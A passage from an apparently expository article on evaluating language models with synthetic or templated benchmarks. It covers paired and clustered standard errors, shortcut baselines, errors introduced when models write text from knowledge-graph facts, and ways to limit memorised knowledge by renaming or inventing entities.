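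Comparing two models on a fixed set of templates is a claim of the narrower kind, and pairing their answers makes the estimate more precise still. Suppose models A and B answer the same 500 questions. Only A is right on 60, only B is right on 40, and both are right or both are wrong on the rest, so A leads by four points. Treating the two scores as separate samples gives this lead a standard error of about 3.2 points. Miller's paired method calculates the standard error from the difference on each question. This reduces it to 2.0 points because difficulty shared by both models cancels out.

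A paired difference can still mislead when the claim extends beyond the templates in the test. Suppose A gets all ten questions right on each of two templates where B gets none, and the models score the same on each of the other 48. Applying the clustered formula to the differences gives a standard error of 2.8 points. A is better on this test, but this is weak evidence that it would be better with other templates.

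*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) made templates from 100 school mathematics problems and generated 50 variants of each by changing the names and numbers. Models did worse on the 5,000 variants than on the 100 originals, which the paper took as a sign that they lacked genuine logical reasoning. Its significance test compared 50 scores, one for each set of variants, with the score on the originals. The 50 sets share the same 100 templates, so their agreement partly reflects the templates. The test also treats the score on the originals as exact, although it comes from only 100 problems.

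Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the 25 models and allowed each template its own difficulty. The change was significant for only eight models. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and accounting for this removed the effect for four of the eight. The values that fill a template's slots can therefore make a test harder. The other 12 models may also have been affected, since a comparison with only 100 original questions can easily miss a drop of a few points. The study covers only open models with under 30 billion parameters, all now old.

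Długosz and colleagues connect the error to psychology, where Herbert Clark described it in 1973 as the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Researchers tested people on a particular list of words and drew conclusions about language in general. Lundin and colleagues' intervals for their test of childhood-illness guidelines have the same weakness, because they calculate them as if every question were independent.

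Even the clustered formula assumes that the templates resemble a random sample of the wordings the evaluator cares about. PhantomWiki's templates all come from one small grammar, so an effective sample size of 179 is still too high for a claim about questions in general.

Comparing more than two models also raises the chance of finding a difference where none exists, because there are more pairs to test. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and compared all six pairs. At the usual 5% threshold, at least one pair differed significantly in 19% of the runs. On a real set of 1,497 questions and six models, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correcting for the number of comparisons, and three did afterward.

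### People and worlds that recur

Questions can share people as well as templates. In a world of 50 people, 500 questions must reuse the same people. Half of PhantomWiki's templates start from a name, so each person is the starting point of five questions on average, and a popular person may appear in the middle of many more. A model that misreads one article will get several questions wrong for the same reason. The evaluator can group the questions by person and apply the same formulas, although a question with a long chain belongs to several groups.

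All questions about a world also share the same set of articles. The resulting correlation may be tiny, but it matters because the groups are large. Suppose a test has three worlds with 500 questions each, and results on two questions from the same world have a correlation of 0.01. The design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.01, or about 6, so the 1,500 questions provide about as much evidence as 250 independent ones.

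Gong and colleagues' standard errors come from three worlds with identical templates, so they reflect variation between worlds but not the effect of wording. Three values also give an imprecise estimate of the spread, which means a 95% interval has to extend 4.3 standard errors either way instead of the usual two. For Llama-3.3-70B reading the articles of 50 people, the reported standard error is 1.75 points, and the interval extends about 7.5 points either way.

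This part of the problem is easy to fix because the program can make a new world in seconds. An evaluator who can ask 1,500 questions would learn more from 150 worlds with ten questions each than from three worlds with 500 each, provided the worlds are small enough to keep the extra reading manageable.

### Shortcuts and how to expose them

Regular text also lets a model find the right answer without the skill the test is meant to measure. A bigger sample doesn't help, because the shortcut works on every question of the same form. The evaluator needs to run a baseline that uses only the shortcut and see how well it does.

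The simplest control always gives the most common answer, as in the comparison with BERT-large on LAMA. Inventing a world makes names hard to guess, but counts can still be easy to guess. "How many" questions make up 17 of PhantomWiki's 50 templates. If 40% of these questions had the answer 1, a program that always replied "1" would score 13.6 overall, more than any model achieved with basic retrieval in a world of 5,000 people. Gong and colleagues' main results include no such baseline. It should use each template's most common answer in a different world, so that it can't benefit from the test's own answers.

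A second control is a parser, a short program that matches each sentence against the known patterns. A PhantomWiki article always states a job as "The job of [name] is [job].", so a parser could recover the triples, run the queries and presumably get everything right. The test would still be useful, but this result would show that its difficulty doesn't come from understanding the sentences, so the evaluator should look for the cause of a model's errors in searching, following chains or listing every answer. The parser also checks the generator, because any difference between the parser's answers and the answer key points to a bug in one of the two programs.

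Multiple-choice tests need a control for word overlap. De Silva and colleagues built one that picks the option most similar in wording to the question. With ten options, it scored 38.9%, better than 14 of the 29 language models. They then masked every word that occurred in both the question and exactly one option. The four leading models lost only 2.1 points on average, so word overlap explains little of their success, though it may explain more of the success of weaker models.

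A more demanding control changes the facts but keeps the form. De Silva and colleagues reversed the comparisons in their rules, so that "above" became "below", and added the option "None of the above", which was now correct. The model that did best on the original test still chose the old answer 63% of the time, and none of the eight models chose the new one on more than 24% of the questions. Part of the reason may be that models generally tend to avoid "None of the above". A few unchanged questions with that option would show whether they do.

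Held-out templates test whether a method works beyond the forms it was built on. An evaluator can use some templates for a prompt's worked examples, or for training a model, and test on the others. In *FRASE*, Diallo and Zouaq (2025) trained models to translate questions into database queries, using a question set with 30 templates and a human rewording of every question. The best model, Phi-4, answered 37% of the templated questions correctly but only 21% of the rewordings (14% in another of their tables). Part of the drop may come from faulty rewordings, since Zhang and colleagues' audit found many errors in this family of question sets.

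When Diallo and Zouaq held out six templates instead, accuracy rose to 41%. They suggest that the model wrote shorter queries with fewer mistakes, but the result may also be noise. The six templates supplied 3,024 test questions, but with a ρ of 0.2 these would be equivalent to at most 30 independent ones, and the standard error would be about nine points. Repeating the split several times with different held-out templates would give a more stable estimate.

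## Can a language model write the text without spoiling the answer key?

Templates limit the variety of a test, and the obvious remedy is to have a language model write the text. Test makers disagree about whether this is safe. Gong and colleagues tried Llama-3.3-70B for PhantomWiki but gave it up because they couldn't guarantee correct text without extra cost and outside supervision. They don't report how many errors the model made. Gu and colleagues, who consider such templates too simple, had GPT-5-mini write all 6,290 pages of their SynthWorlds corpora.

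The answer key comes from the triples whether a template or a language model writes the text. The risk is that answers that are true of the world may no longer match the text, which is all the tested model is given.

### Four ways to spoil a key

Suppose a language model writes the articles about the Brells. It can go wrong in at least four ways:

| Fault | What the text contains | Effect |
|---|---|---|
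| Omission | Pim Tarro's page never mentions a job. | The key for the job of Oren's friend is still "baker", but no reader can find it. |
| Alteration | "Pim Tarro is a butcher." | A careful reader answers "butcher" and gets no marks. |
| Addition | "Ada Brell, who is also a baker, has two children." | A careful reader lists three bakers, and the key has two. |
| Ambiguous reference | "Ada Brell is the mother of Lise Brell. She is a baker." | A reader may take Ada to be the baker. |

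Omitting or altering a fact damages any question that uses it. Adding facts mainly damages questions that ask for counts or lists, because the key treats everything outside the triples as false. Even a true addition can make a question easier than intended. If Oren's page mentions "his friend Pim, a baker", the key is still right, but a question that should require reading two pages can be answered from one.

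### How often current models get it wrong

Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, tested how well six systems turn small graphs into text. Two had trained on the benchmark's own examples (fine-tuning), and the other four were general models that got only instructions and three examples. Two judge models checked each text for unsupported facts, wrong names or values, and wrong relations, and decided whether it expressed each triple. The table shows the results on 1,862 graphs of one to seven triples, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's verdicts before the slash and GLM-5.3-Flash's after it.

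| System | Texts with at least one error (%) | Triples expressed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| T5-large, fine-tuned | 17.5 / 12.1 | 95.6 / 96.5 |
| T5-Gemma2, fine-tuned | 23.2 / 16.4 | 95.4 / 96.3 |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 9.7 / 5.3 | 98.9 / 99.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.2 / 3.4 | 99.2 / 99.7 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 8.5 / 3.5 | 99.1 / 99.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4.5 / 2.4 | 99.2 / 99.6 |

The general models left out about 1% of the triples or fewer. They ran with reasoning switched off, and stronger models exist, so the best current systems probably do better.

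The error column is less trustworthy. One researcher read the texts that T5-large and Nemotron-3-Ultra wrote for the same 110 graphs, and a second settled the disputed cases. They found faults in 14 of T5-large's texts, mostly corrupted names and wrong or reversed relations, and in nine of Nemotron's, all of which added plausible information that the graph didn't contain. The judge models were good at finding omissions and corrupted facts, but they flagged only one of the 12 additions in the two sets. DeepSeek flagged six of Nemotron's texts, but only one of them was among the nine that the researchers flagged.

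On this evidence, a good general model adds something unsupported to about 8% of short texts. The sample is small, so the true figure could be from about 4% to 15%. Many of these additions would never affect a question.

Errors also depend on the prompt. With a one-line prompt, GPT-5 mini turned a triple about a footballer's club into "Abel Hernandez is a club for the Uruguay national football team". A longer prompt removed such errors, but it also said that relations are undirected. Anyone testing directed relations such as "mother of" would have to remove that line.

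### Why a 1% error rate matters

Lost facts add up over a question in the same way as StepGame's faulty sentences add up over a story. If rendering preserves each fact with probability *f*, independently of the others, a question that needs *k* facts loses its support with probability

1 − *f*^*k*

| Facts needed | *f* = 99.9% | *f* = 99% | *f* = 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
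| 4 | 0.4% | 3.9% | 11.5% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 26.3% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 18.2% | 45.6% |

If the language model writes 99% of the facts correctly, a reader who never makes a mistake would score about 99% on one-fact questions and 90% on ten-fact questions. This drop would look like reasoning that gets worse with each step.

Real models also make mistakes, which lower the score further. If a model gets each step right with probability *a*, its score on *k*-step questions is about (*af*)^*k*. With *a* = 0.98 and *f* = 0.99, it scores about 74% on ten-step questions, compared with 82% if the text were correct. An evaluator who has measured *f* on a sample can divide the score by *f*^*k* to roughly estimate the model's own performance.

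Long lists are as fragile as long chains. In a PhantomWiki world where 16 people share each job, text with 99% fidelity would omit at least one of the 16 facts for 15% of jobs, and a count of the people in any of those jobs would be wrong.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely everywhere, which isn't quite true. According to DeepSeek's verdicts, GPT-5 mini left out a triple in 0.2% of texts about one triple and in 5.3% of texts about five. Independent errors would have raised the rate only to about 1%. An error rate measured on short texts may therefore be too low for pages with 25 facts. A missing fact also affects every question that uses it, so failures come in groups.

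Spencer measured the effect of damaged facts in a related setting, where memory systems condense a user's chats and emails into notes and a model answers questions from the notes. The model missed 24.2% of the questions when the notes had lost or distorted the relevant fact, compared with 1.6% when the notes recorded it accurately. Of all the missed questions, 79% involved a lost or distorted fact. The same model graded the notes and the answers, so some of the link may come from how that model grades.

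### Checking the text against the facts

Test makers have several ways to check model-written text, and each catches different faults:

| Check | Omissions | Alterations | Additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model confirms that each fact is in the text | Yes | Mostly | No |
| A model extracts triples from the text and a program compares them with the originals | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the extraction is accurate |
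| A program checks names and numbers | Only missing names or numbers | Not reversed relations | Only new names or numbers |
| A model answers the test questions from the text | Only if a question needs the fact | Only if a question needs the fact | Only if an answer changes |
| People read a sample | Yes | Yes | Only if they look for them |

Gu and colleagues combined several of these and also made additions less likely. GPT-5-mini wrote each page about the invented version of the world, and a later step put the real names in. The invented names matter because a model writing about Austria may mention Vienna unprompted, but it has learned no facts about a made-up country that it could add. In early trials, the pages sometimes described one person as both the son and the father of another. This happened when the page's subject came first in some of the triples given to the model and second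 in others, so the researchers kept only the more common direction for each page.

A program then rejected any page that mentioned an entity outside the supplied facts. GPT-5-mini listed which of the supplied facts each page contained, and the question generator used only those, so a missing fact reduced what could be asked instead of causing an error. An evaluator could go further and recompute the whole answer key from the confirmed facts, so that counts and lists also match the text.

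Two researchers checked 798 facts on 28 pages. The pages expressed 98.8% of the facts and contradicted none, so the true contradiction rate is probably below 0.4%. The researchers went through the facts one by one, so their check was not designed to find sentences that the model had added. Another researcher found nothing wrong with 30 pairs of questions, but a sample that small is compatible with a fault rate of nearly 10%.

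Writing the pages cost $176, or about three cents per page for both versions. At that rate, a million pages would cost about $28,000, while templates cost almost nothing to run.

Spencer's *Ground Truth First*, from July 2026, separates the facts from the writing even further. Its seeded script labels each dated fact in the fictional user's life with how quickly that kind of fact changes, from permanent to fleeting, and with a channel, either a chat or an email that the user sent or received. Amazon's Nova Pro model then writes each chat or email from a list of facts it must contain. A verifier checks that the text includes every listed fact. If one is missing, Nova Pro writes the text again, and after several failed attempts the generator keeps the text with a warning. The questions are generated mechanically from the script, never from the text.

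A final check gives a model the user's complete chats and emails and asks it every question. The model answered 215 of 220 correctly (97.7%), and Spencer dropped the other five. All five depended on facts that appeared only in someone else's email, such as a message from a relative, and the model declined to state them as true. The script counted these facts as true, but a cautious reader had good reason to doubt them. Checks of individual facts would not find this mismatch.

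Spencer doesn't report how many facts failed the verifier or how many texts kept a warning, so the 97.7% measures the questions, not the quality of the writing. The verifier also doesn't check for added content. The final check caught one case where Nova Pro had invented content, but Spencer points out that a model can answer correctly even when the text contains unsupported additions or accidental shortcuts.

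Simple filters suit smaller jobs, such as rewording a finished question. *EMemBench* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) generates questions about an agent's own play in a video game and computes the answers from the game's records. It can reword a question, but a filter keeps the original unless the new version preserves all numbers and game terms and remains a single English question. One template produces "Did your food value first fall below 7 happen before you first collect wood?", which rewording would improve. But the filter would accept "Did you first collect wood before your food fell below 7?", which keeps the number and the terms but reverses the order of events, and with it the correct answer.

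### When a model writes the questions

A question is short, so one wrong word can change its answer. Liang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *ChronoSynth* for graphs whose facts have dates. When they asked models directly for a question with a given answer, the models could write a fluent question that used "before" instead of "after" or left out the event it was supposed to refer to.

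Their system is closer to a set of templates than it first appears. It replaces the names and dates in existing questions with slots, looks for patterns with the right time condition, fills in the new facts and has a model produce the final wording. To check the question, a model that sees only the question and the graph translates it into a small query, and a program runs the query and compares the result with the intended answers. If they differ, the system looks for a small correction, such as changing "first" to "last". If it can't confirm a correction, it keeps the question as it was, though a test maker should discard it.

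Three people rated questions for 50 graphs from each of two datasets, without knowing which method had produced each question. On a scale from 1 to 5, ChronoSynth averaged 2.87 to 2.99 for fluency, keeping the time condition and being answerable. Three rival methods, including a plain prompt, averaged 2.29 to 2.45. ChronoSynth was clearly better, but it still fell just short of a 3, the score for noticeably awkward wording or an incomplete or ambiguous time condition. All four methods used GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, and newer ones would probably do better. The raters saw no human-written or purely templated questions, so the ratings don't show whether a model beats a template. Each method also got nearly the same score on all three criteria, which suggests that the raters mostly recorded one overall impression.

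An indirect test better shows how much meaning the questions lost. Liang and colleagues trained a small model on 1,000 questions from each method, using the same graphs and answers each time, and tested it on the original questions. On the harder dataset, the model got 92.0% right after training on the original questions, 86.4% after training on ChronoSynth's, and 73.4% after training on the plain prompt's. Some of the gap may reflect unfamiliar wording, but questions that don't match their answers would also train the model to answer incorrectly.

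### When the checker is also a model

Most of these checks rely on a language model, which can make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the text. In SynthWorlds, GPT-5-mini both wrote the pages and confirmed the facts. Spencer used different model families for writing and judging, a sensible precaution that may not be enough. The two judges that overlooked almost all the additions in Priyanka and colleagues' sample came from different companies.

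Judges can also differ in strictness. When Spencer had a second model grade 8,985 answers again, it agreed with the first on 87.9%. The second model rejected 1,029 answers that the first had accepted, and accepted only 54 that the first had rejected. A pass rate therefore depends partly on which model does the grading.

A program can confirm, without a language model, that every name, number and date from the triples occurs in the text and that no other names do. It can't tell whether Ada is Lise's mother or the reverse, whether "she" means Ada or Lise, or whether the model has added that Ada is a baker, so a reader has to check for those faults.

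Evaluators can measure how well that reader checks the text by planting faults. The program has all the triples, so it can delete a sentence from a page, swap two names or insert a false statement, and record how often the checker notices each kind. If 1% of facts are missing, the checker catches nine omissions in ten, and the writer replaces every flagged text, about 0.1% of facts will still be missing. The share of ten-fact questions with at least one fact missing falls from about 10% to 1%. False alarms do little harm, because the writer can try again. But if the checker misses nearly all additions, as the two judges did, repeating the check won't help, and people have to look for additions in a sample. They should count pages rather than facts, since an addition can be anywhere on a page. Even if they find none on 28 pages, up to about 10% of pages could contain one.

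Translating a question back into a query and comparing only the answers can miss a change in meaning, as KGQAGen's check can. In the Brell world, "Who is the sibling of Oren Brell?" and "Which child of Ada Brell is a baker?" both have the answer Lise. Liang and colleagues therefore compare the queries as well as the answers. With invented worlds, the program can more simply run both queries on a hundred other worlds, since two queries with different meanings will almost certainly give different answers in some of them.

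With an invented world, researchers can also turn the same triples into text twice, once with templates and once with a model, and ask the same questions about both versions. If strong models answer a question correctly from the templated text but not from the model-written text, the model-written text may have lost a fact, or it may only be harder to read. People would need to read only those cases to find out which.

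## What happens when the model already knows the facts?

Rewording a test can remove wording contamination but not fact contamination, because the answers stay the same. Gu and colleagues give the example of MuSiQue, a set of multi-hop questions from 2021. Its makers wanted questions that no model could answer without the accompanying text, but Llama-3.3-70B later scored an F1 of over 26 out of 100 without it. Some of that score may come from wording contamination, since the questions are public.

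Suppose a model finds the answer in the documents with probability *r* and, when it doesn't, remembers it with probability *k*. Its score is then

*s* = *r* + (1 − *r*)*k*

With *r* = 0.5 and *k* = 0.26, the model scores 0.63, while an equally good reader with no relevant knowledge scores 0.5. An evaluator who has measured *k* in a closed-book test can solve for *r*, as in the correction for guessing on LAMA. But the formula assumes that knowing an answer doesn't affect the search for it, and the SynthWorlds results below show that it does.

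### Tests that need real facts

Fact contamination is not a flaw in a closed-book test, which measures what the model already knows. In GraphEval, a closed-book test by Liu and colleagues, the model labels each statement true or false, or answers "I don't know". The statements draw on more than 10 million facts from DBpedia, a knowledge graph based on Wikipedia.

Having a large model write millions of answers would take a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues therefore collect its answers to a small sample of statements and train a small classifier on them. The classifier uses the model's internal activations after it processes a statement to predict which of the three answers it would give. Each statement then needs one pass through the model instead of a written reply.

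GraphEval reports three figures. Correctness is the share of right answers, truthfulness also gives credit for "I don't know", and informativeness counts every answer except "I don't know", right or wrong. A model that always says "I don't know" is 100% truthful and 0% informative, so neither figure means much alone.

In the Llama 2 family, the classifier worked about as well with activations from the 7-billion-parameter model as with those from the 70-billion-parameter one, and Liu and colleagues use the smaller model to save computing. But if a small model's activations predict a large model's answers, the classifier may have learned which statements are hard in general, and may miss what is specific to the model being tested.

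A closed-book score also depends on how well known the tested entities are, because training data contains far more text about Dante than about a minor official of his century. A model that correctly answers 90% of questions about famous entities and 20% of those about obscure ones scores 55% on a test with equal numbers of both, but 27% if only one entity in ten is famous. Liu and colleagues point out that a random sample from a graph can favour popular subjects with many links. Testing the whole graph avoids this, but most entities in a graph of millions are obscure, so the average mainly reflects them. Liu and colleagues also analyse the results by number of links and by page views, which is more informative than an average over either a random sample or the whole graph.

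Using obscure entities in a reading test lowers *k*, because a model is unlikely to know them, but it doesn't bring *k* to zero, and the evaluator would have to measure *k* again for every new model. If the evaluator instead removes the questions a model can answer from memory, each model takes a different test.

### Changing one fact

A more direct remedy is to change the fact. If the supplied page gives Dante's birthplace as Pisa, a model that answers "Florence" has not used the page. *ALCUNA* (Yin, Huang and Wan, 2023) reports that earlier studies did this by replacing an entity in a sentence with another existing one, to contradict what the model had learned.

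Changing Dante's birthplace can create conflicts with other pages. One page may list him among the natives of Florence, and another may describe his exile from his home city. Changing the triple and rendering all the pages again corrects the list of natives and the answer key for "Which poets were born in Florence?". It doesn't correct the passages about his exile or his baptism in Florence unless the program has rules that connect those events to his birthplace.

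Even if the pages agree with one another, they still contradict what the model knows. A model that answers "Florence" from memory may have failed to read the page, or it may have read the page and concluded that it was wrong, as a good assistant sometimes should. Changed facts are therefore a reasonable way to test whether a model follows a document over its own knowledge, but a poor way to test how well it reads.

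### Renaming everything

Gu and colleagues avoid the contradictions by keeping the facts and changing all the names at once. For SynthWorlds, they started with Wikidata entities from Wikipedia's list of popular pages, added neighbours in 11 rounds, and kept only entities with at least 19 links within the sample. They then used GPT-4o-mini to generate a new name for each named entity from its type and the new names of related entities, without giving it the real name.

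The order of renaming matters because some names contain others. The city of Vancouver is named after the explorer George Vancouver, so when the city becomes Metronis, he has to become Altheon Metronis. A new name also has to suit the type of thing it names, so a river gets a river's name. Dates move by 39 years, which preserves their order and the time between them. Gu and colleagues left out other numbers, because a renamed mountain 8,848 metres tall is still obviously Everest.

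Ordinary words such as "oxygen" are not renamed, and some of them can reveal a disguised name. For example, if a page says that einsteinium is named after a renamed scientist, the scientist must be Einstein. Gu and colleagues removed the pages where this could happen. They also told GPT-5-mini that each disguised page was about a real entity under a false name, asked it to guess the entity, and removed every page it identified. This check cost $188, slightly more than writing the pages.

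The result is two sets of 6,290 pages with the same sentences but different names. (The paper's list of contributions has 6,920 pages, probably with two digits swapped, since its table of statistics and data description both have 6,290.) Each set contains about 161,000 facts and comes with 1,200 multi-hop questions that need two to four steps.

Because the two worlds differ only in their names and dates, the difference in score estimates how much a model gains from stored knowledge. Gu and colleagues call this the knowledge advantage:

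KA = *P*ᵣₑₐₗ − *P*ᵢₙᵥₑₙₜₑ𝒹

The table shows the F1 scores of two models in four settings. In the first, the model had no documents. In the second, a search tool fetched documents once before the model answered. In the third, the model alternated between searching and reasoning for up to ten steps. In the fourth, the model received ten pages, including the two to four it needed, so it didn't have to search.

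| Setting | GPT-5-mini, real names | Invented names | Advantage | Gemini-2.0-Flash, real names | Invented names | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 19.4 | 0.6 | 18.8 |
| One search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 | 37.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 |
| Search and reasoning in turn | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 | 46.8 | 38.3 | 8.5 |
| Needed pages supplied | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 | 75.4 | 80.3 | −4.9 |

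One search raised all the scores but widened the gap, by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini, 1.3 for Gemini, 5.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 1.7 for gpt-oss-120b. Each score has a margin of error of two to three points or more, so no single increase in the gap is convincing, but the gap widened for all four models.

The formula at the start of this section underestimates the benefit of real names here. GPT-5-mini scored 24.4 with invented names and one search, and 21.6 from memory alone, so the formula predicts about 41 with real names. The actual score was 49.8, partly because the search tool found more of the needed pages when the names were real. On average, its first five results included 56% of those pages with real names and 45% with invented ones.

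The search tool is also built from language models, so it can have stored knowledge too. One question asks when the screenwriter of *The City on the Edge of Forever*, an episode of *Star Trek*, received a nomination for a certain award. A tool that associates the episode with Harlan Ellison can fetch his page at once. If the names are invented, nothing in the question leads to the screenwriter's page. Basic retrieval had the same problem in PhantomWiki. Testing a system on real documents may therefore overestimate how well it will search a company's private files, even if the model that writes the answers knows nothing about the test documents.

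Alternating between search and reasoning removes this obstacle. It made the gap 5.2 points smaller than the closed-book gap for GPT-5-mini and 10.3 points smaller for Gemini. But a narrower gap doesn't always mean a better system. The gap of gpt-oss-20b fell from 20.8 points with one search to 12.3 with the alternating method, mostly because its score on real names fell from 41.0 to 30.7. According to Gu and colleagues, the gpt-oss models had trouble following the prompt's format.

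When the needed pages were in the prompt, real names did not help. GPT-5-mini scored two points lower with real names, which is within the margin of error, but both gpt-oss models scored nine or ten points higher with invented names. Gu and colleagues suggest that stored knowledge distracted the gpt-oss models from the pages. The scoring may also contribute. One question asks which conflict a certain German head of state took part in, and the answer key gives the Napoleonic Wars. He is William I, who also led Prussia in its 1870 war with France. A model that recognises him could correctly name that war and be marked wrong, whereas a model given an invented name has only the page to go on.

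The conversion to real names was not perfect either. One example question in the real-name version asks when someone began living in "Arathon", which looks like an invented name that the conversion missed. If many questions have this fault, the real-name scores are too low, and knowing the facts helps more than measured.

Gu and colleagues also tested whether an agent could follow links from one page to another in at most 30 steps. When it saw only the links, GPT-5-mini reached the target in 50.8% of the tasks with real names and 19.8% of those with invented names. Adding the text of the pages raised these figures to 52.3% and 30.6%, so the text helped much more when the model had no prior knowledge to use. The text narrowed the gap between real and invented names for all six models, but the gap was still between 9 and 22 points.

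The agents' written reasoning suggests that the advantage came from facts the model already knew. While looking for the Brussels area, one agent reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium and would probably link to pages about Brussels, although no page it had visited mentioned Belgium. In 48% of its steps with links alone, GPT-5-mini mentioned at least one entity it had not yet seen, compared with 35% with the text.

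Renaming also had a large effect in a test of memory. *MEMGYM* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built questions from chains of facts in research papers and Wikipedia articles. An agent finds the facts one search at a time and has to remember the early ones until the end, so a model without memory should fail. In a pilot run, however, models without memory scored between 0.70 and 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, because they had learned the answers in training.

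Xu and colleagues then had a language model list the people, organisations, methods, numbers and years in each item and invent a substitute for each one. A program made the same substitutions in the questions, answers and documents. In the next main run, models without memory averaged 0.113, while models that received all the necessary facts averaged 0.808.

The drop can't be attributed entirely to renaming, because Xu and colleagues also repaired their checking and retry steps between the two runs, and one of the checks discards questions on which a model without memory scores above 0.5. In a later version of the test, the scores without memory were 0.330 on three-step questions, 0.290 on four-step questions and 0.009 on longer ones. The average over the 1,194 questions is about 0.27, more than twice the figure from the earlier run. An ablation that changed only the names would show how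 much of the original problem the names caused.

### What renaming leaves behind

A renamed world still has the structure of the real one. The table compares two versions of the SynthWorlds page about the science fiction writer Robert Silverberg.

| | Real page | Renamed page |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Robert Silverberg | Yardley Raleth Quor |
| Born | 15 January 1935 in Brooklyn | 15 January 1974 in Myrthwood |
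| Genre | Science fiction | Science fiction |
| Start of career | 1955 | 1994 |
| First and last awards | 1969 and 2004 | 2008 and 2043 |
| Influences | Jack Vance and Roger Zelazny | Caelian Casado and Fythar Rees |
| Native language | English | Velthar |
| Religion | Judaism | Veltharion |

The day and month of birth are the same, and so are the genre and the intervals between the awards. A reader who suspected a disguise could look for a science fiction writer born on 15 January and then check the awards. Mumbai's counterpart, Crescendo, has a similar clue. It belongs to a state called Lumeria until 14 August 1986, exactly 39 years after the last full day of British rule in India. Moving every date by the same number of days, instead of by whole years, would remove this clue and still keep the order and the intervals.

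The guessing check can show only that GPT-5-mini didn't recognise a page. A stronger model might recognise it, and a model that reads many pages has more clues than one that sees them one at a time. Crescendo, for example, has five twin cities, each with its own page and links. A model that confidently identified a few pages could use their links to identify neighbouring ones. Models probably don't do this unprompted while answering a question, but the design doesn't prevent it.

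Typical relations also remain in the invented world, mostly because Gu and colleagues want models to be able to use general knowledge, for example that universities have students or that a parent's parent is a grandparent. This knowledge also lets a model guess that the University of Metronis links to Metronis without reading either page, which may be one reason GPT-5-mini reached nearly a fifth of the targets in that world using only the links.

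Invented names can also add false clues. Quor's native language is Velthar and his religion is Veltharion, which suggests a connection that the original names, English and Judaism, don't. An easy way to measure the effect of such accidents is to rename the same world a second time and compare the scores on the two versions. If they differ by three points, a three-point knowledge advantage could come from the choice of names.

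Scientific text is harder to disguise because the content can identify the source. Even under a different name, a paper that replaces recurrence with attention for machine translation is recognisable to anyone who knows the field. This may be one reason models without memory score well above zero on the shorter MemGym questions.

### Inventing the entities

The structure of the real graph disappears only if the program invents the graph too, as PhantomWiki does. Yin and colleagues instead added invented organisms to a real graph. They started from the Encyclopedia of Life, a database with about 2.4 million groups of organisms and 13.6 million facts about them.

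Their program picks a real organism as the parent and treats the other members of its class as siblings. The new organism then gets its facts in four ways:

- It keeps some of the parent's facts.
- It changes others, by adding random noise to a number or by copying a value from a sibling.
- It loses some of them.
- It gains a few from the siblings.

The invented organism's name combines pieces of related organisms' names, so "alpaca" and "vicuna" give "alcuna". In the paper's example, the alcuna has the same diet as the alpaca but a different body mass. The full test has 3,554 invented organisms and 84,351 questions about them.

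ChatGPT wrote the question templates from the names of the properties. Yin and colleagues checked 100 one-step questions and 100 multi-step ones by hand and found 98% and 95% correct. With samples that small, the true error rates could be as high as about 7% and 11%. One published template, for the property "cingulum location" (a cingulum is a ridge on a tooth), asks for the type of cingulum instead of its location.

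A model that ignores the supplied facts and answers from its stored knowledge of alpacas will still be right about every property that the invented alcuna inherited from the alpaca. Yin and colleagues therefore have a separate group of questions about the properties that the program changed or removed, where the parent's answer is wrong. Models had difficulty distinguishing the new organism from its parent. On these questions, ChatGLM-6B scored 41.4% when the prompt contained only the new organism's facts, 35.0% when it also contained an unrelated organism's facts, and 24.7% when it also contained the parent's.

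A third group of questions combines new and stored facts. For example, the prompt may state that jaguars eat alcunas, and the question may ask what competes with the alcuna's natural enemy. The model has to identify the jaguar from the prompt and then recall its competitor. A wholly invented world can't test this, because the model has no stored facts about it.

These questions are fair only to models that know the real facts. Yin and colleagues first asked each model about the real organisms and kept the 57,413 questions whose background facts all four models could recall. On the questions that combined new and stored facts, ChatGPT scored 41.5% and the other three models scored between 27.5% and 30.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. When the prompt also included the facts about the real organisms in the chain, ChatGLM rose from 27.5% to 44.4%, but the other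 two open models gained only two or three points. All four models date from 2023, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The three groups of questions are still useful because they separately test whether a model can read a new fact, resist an old one, and combine the two.

### Facts later than the training data

An evaluator can also use facts that didn't exist when the model was trained. Yin and colleagues list three problems with this: evaluators have to collect new facts for every generation of models, developers often don't disclose what their training data contains, and models with different cut-off dates need different tests, which makes comparisons unfair.

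A fourth problem is that new facts often follow from old ones. In *Beyond Known Facts*, Amalvy and Huang (2026) trained TLogic, a program that learns rules from dated facts, such as which events usually follow which. They used the earliest 98% of the facts in a subset of YAGO 4.5, a knowledge graph derived from Wikidata, and tested the program on the latest 2%. For 43% of the test queries, a right answer was among its ten best guesses. A language model might make similar guesses about facts from after its training.

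Amalvy and Huang used this predictability to generate future facts instead of waiting for new ones. They had TLogic produce 4,209 for 2026, such as a player joining the Belgian football club Westerlo on 11 January. For each date, the program picks a relation and four possible subjects, TLogic completes the facts, and the program keeps the highest-confidence result that fits the rules of the graph. These rules prevent, for example, a city from being someone's doctoral advisor. The facts only have to be plausible, since the test is whether a model can extract them from a text. Llama-3.3-70B wrote the texts in the style of short news reports.

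They compared these texts with similar ones about real facts from 2022, matching the two sets by relation type and time of year. The model was Mistral-7B, either alone or as part of a larger extraction system that also used GPT-3.5-turbo. To separate the effects of the facts and the dates, they repeated the test with the years swapped. The table gives F1 scores for texts with one fact each. An extracted fact counts as correct only if every part matches.

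| Facts | Dates in the text | Mistral-7B alone | Larger system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, from 2022 | 2022 | 67.9 | 72.9 |
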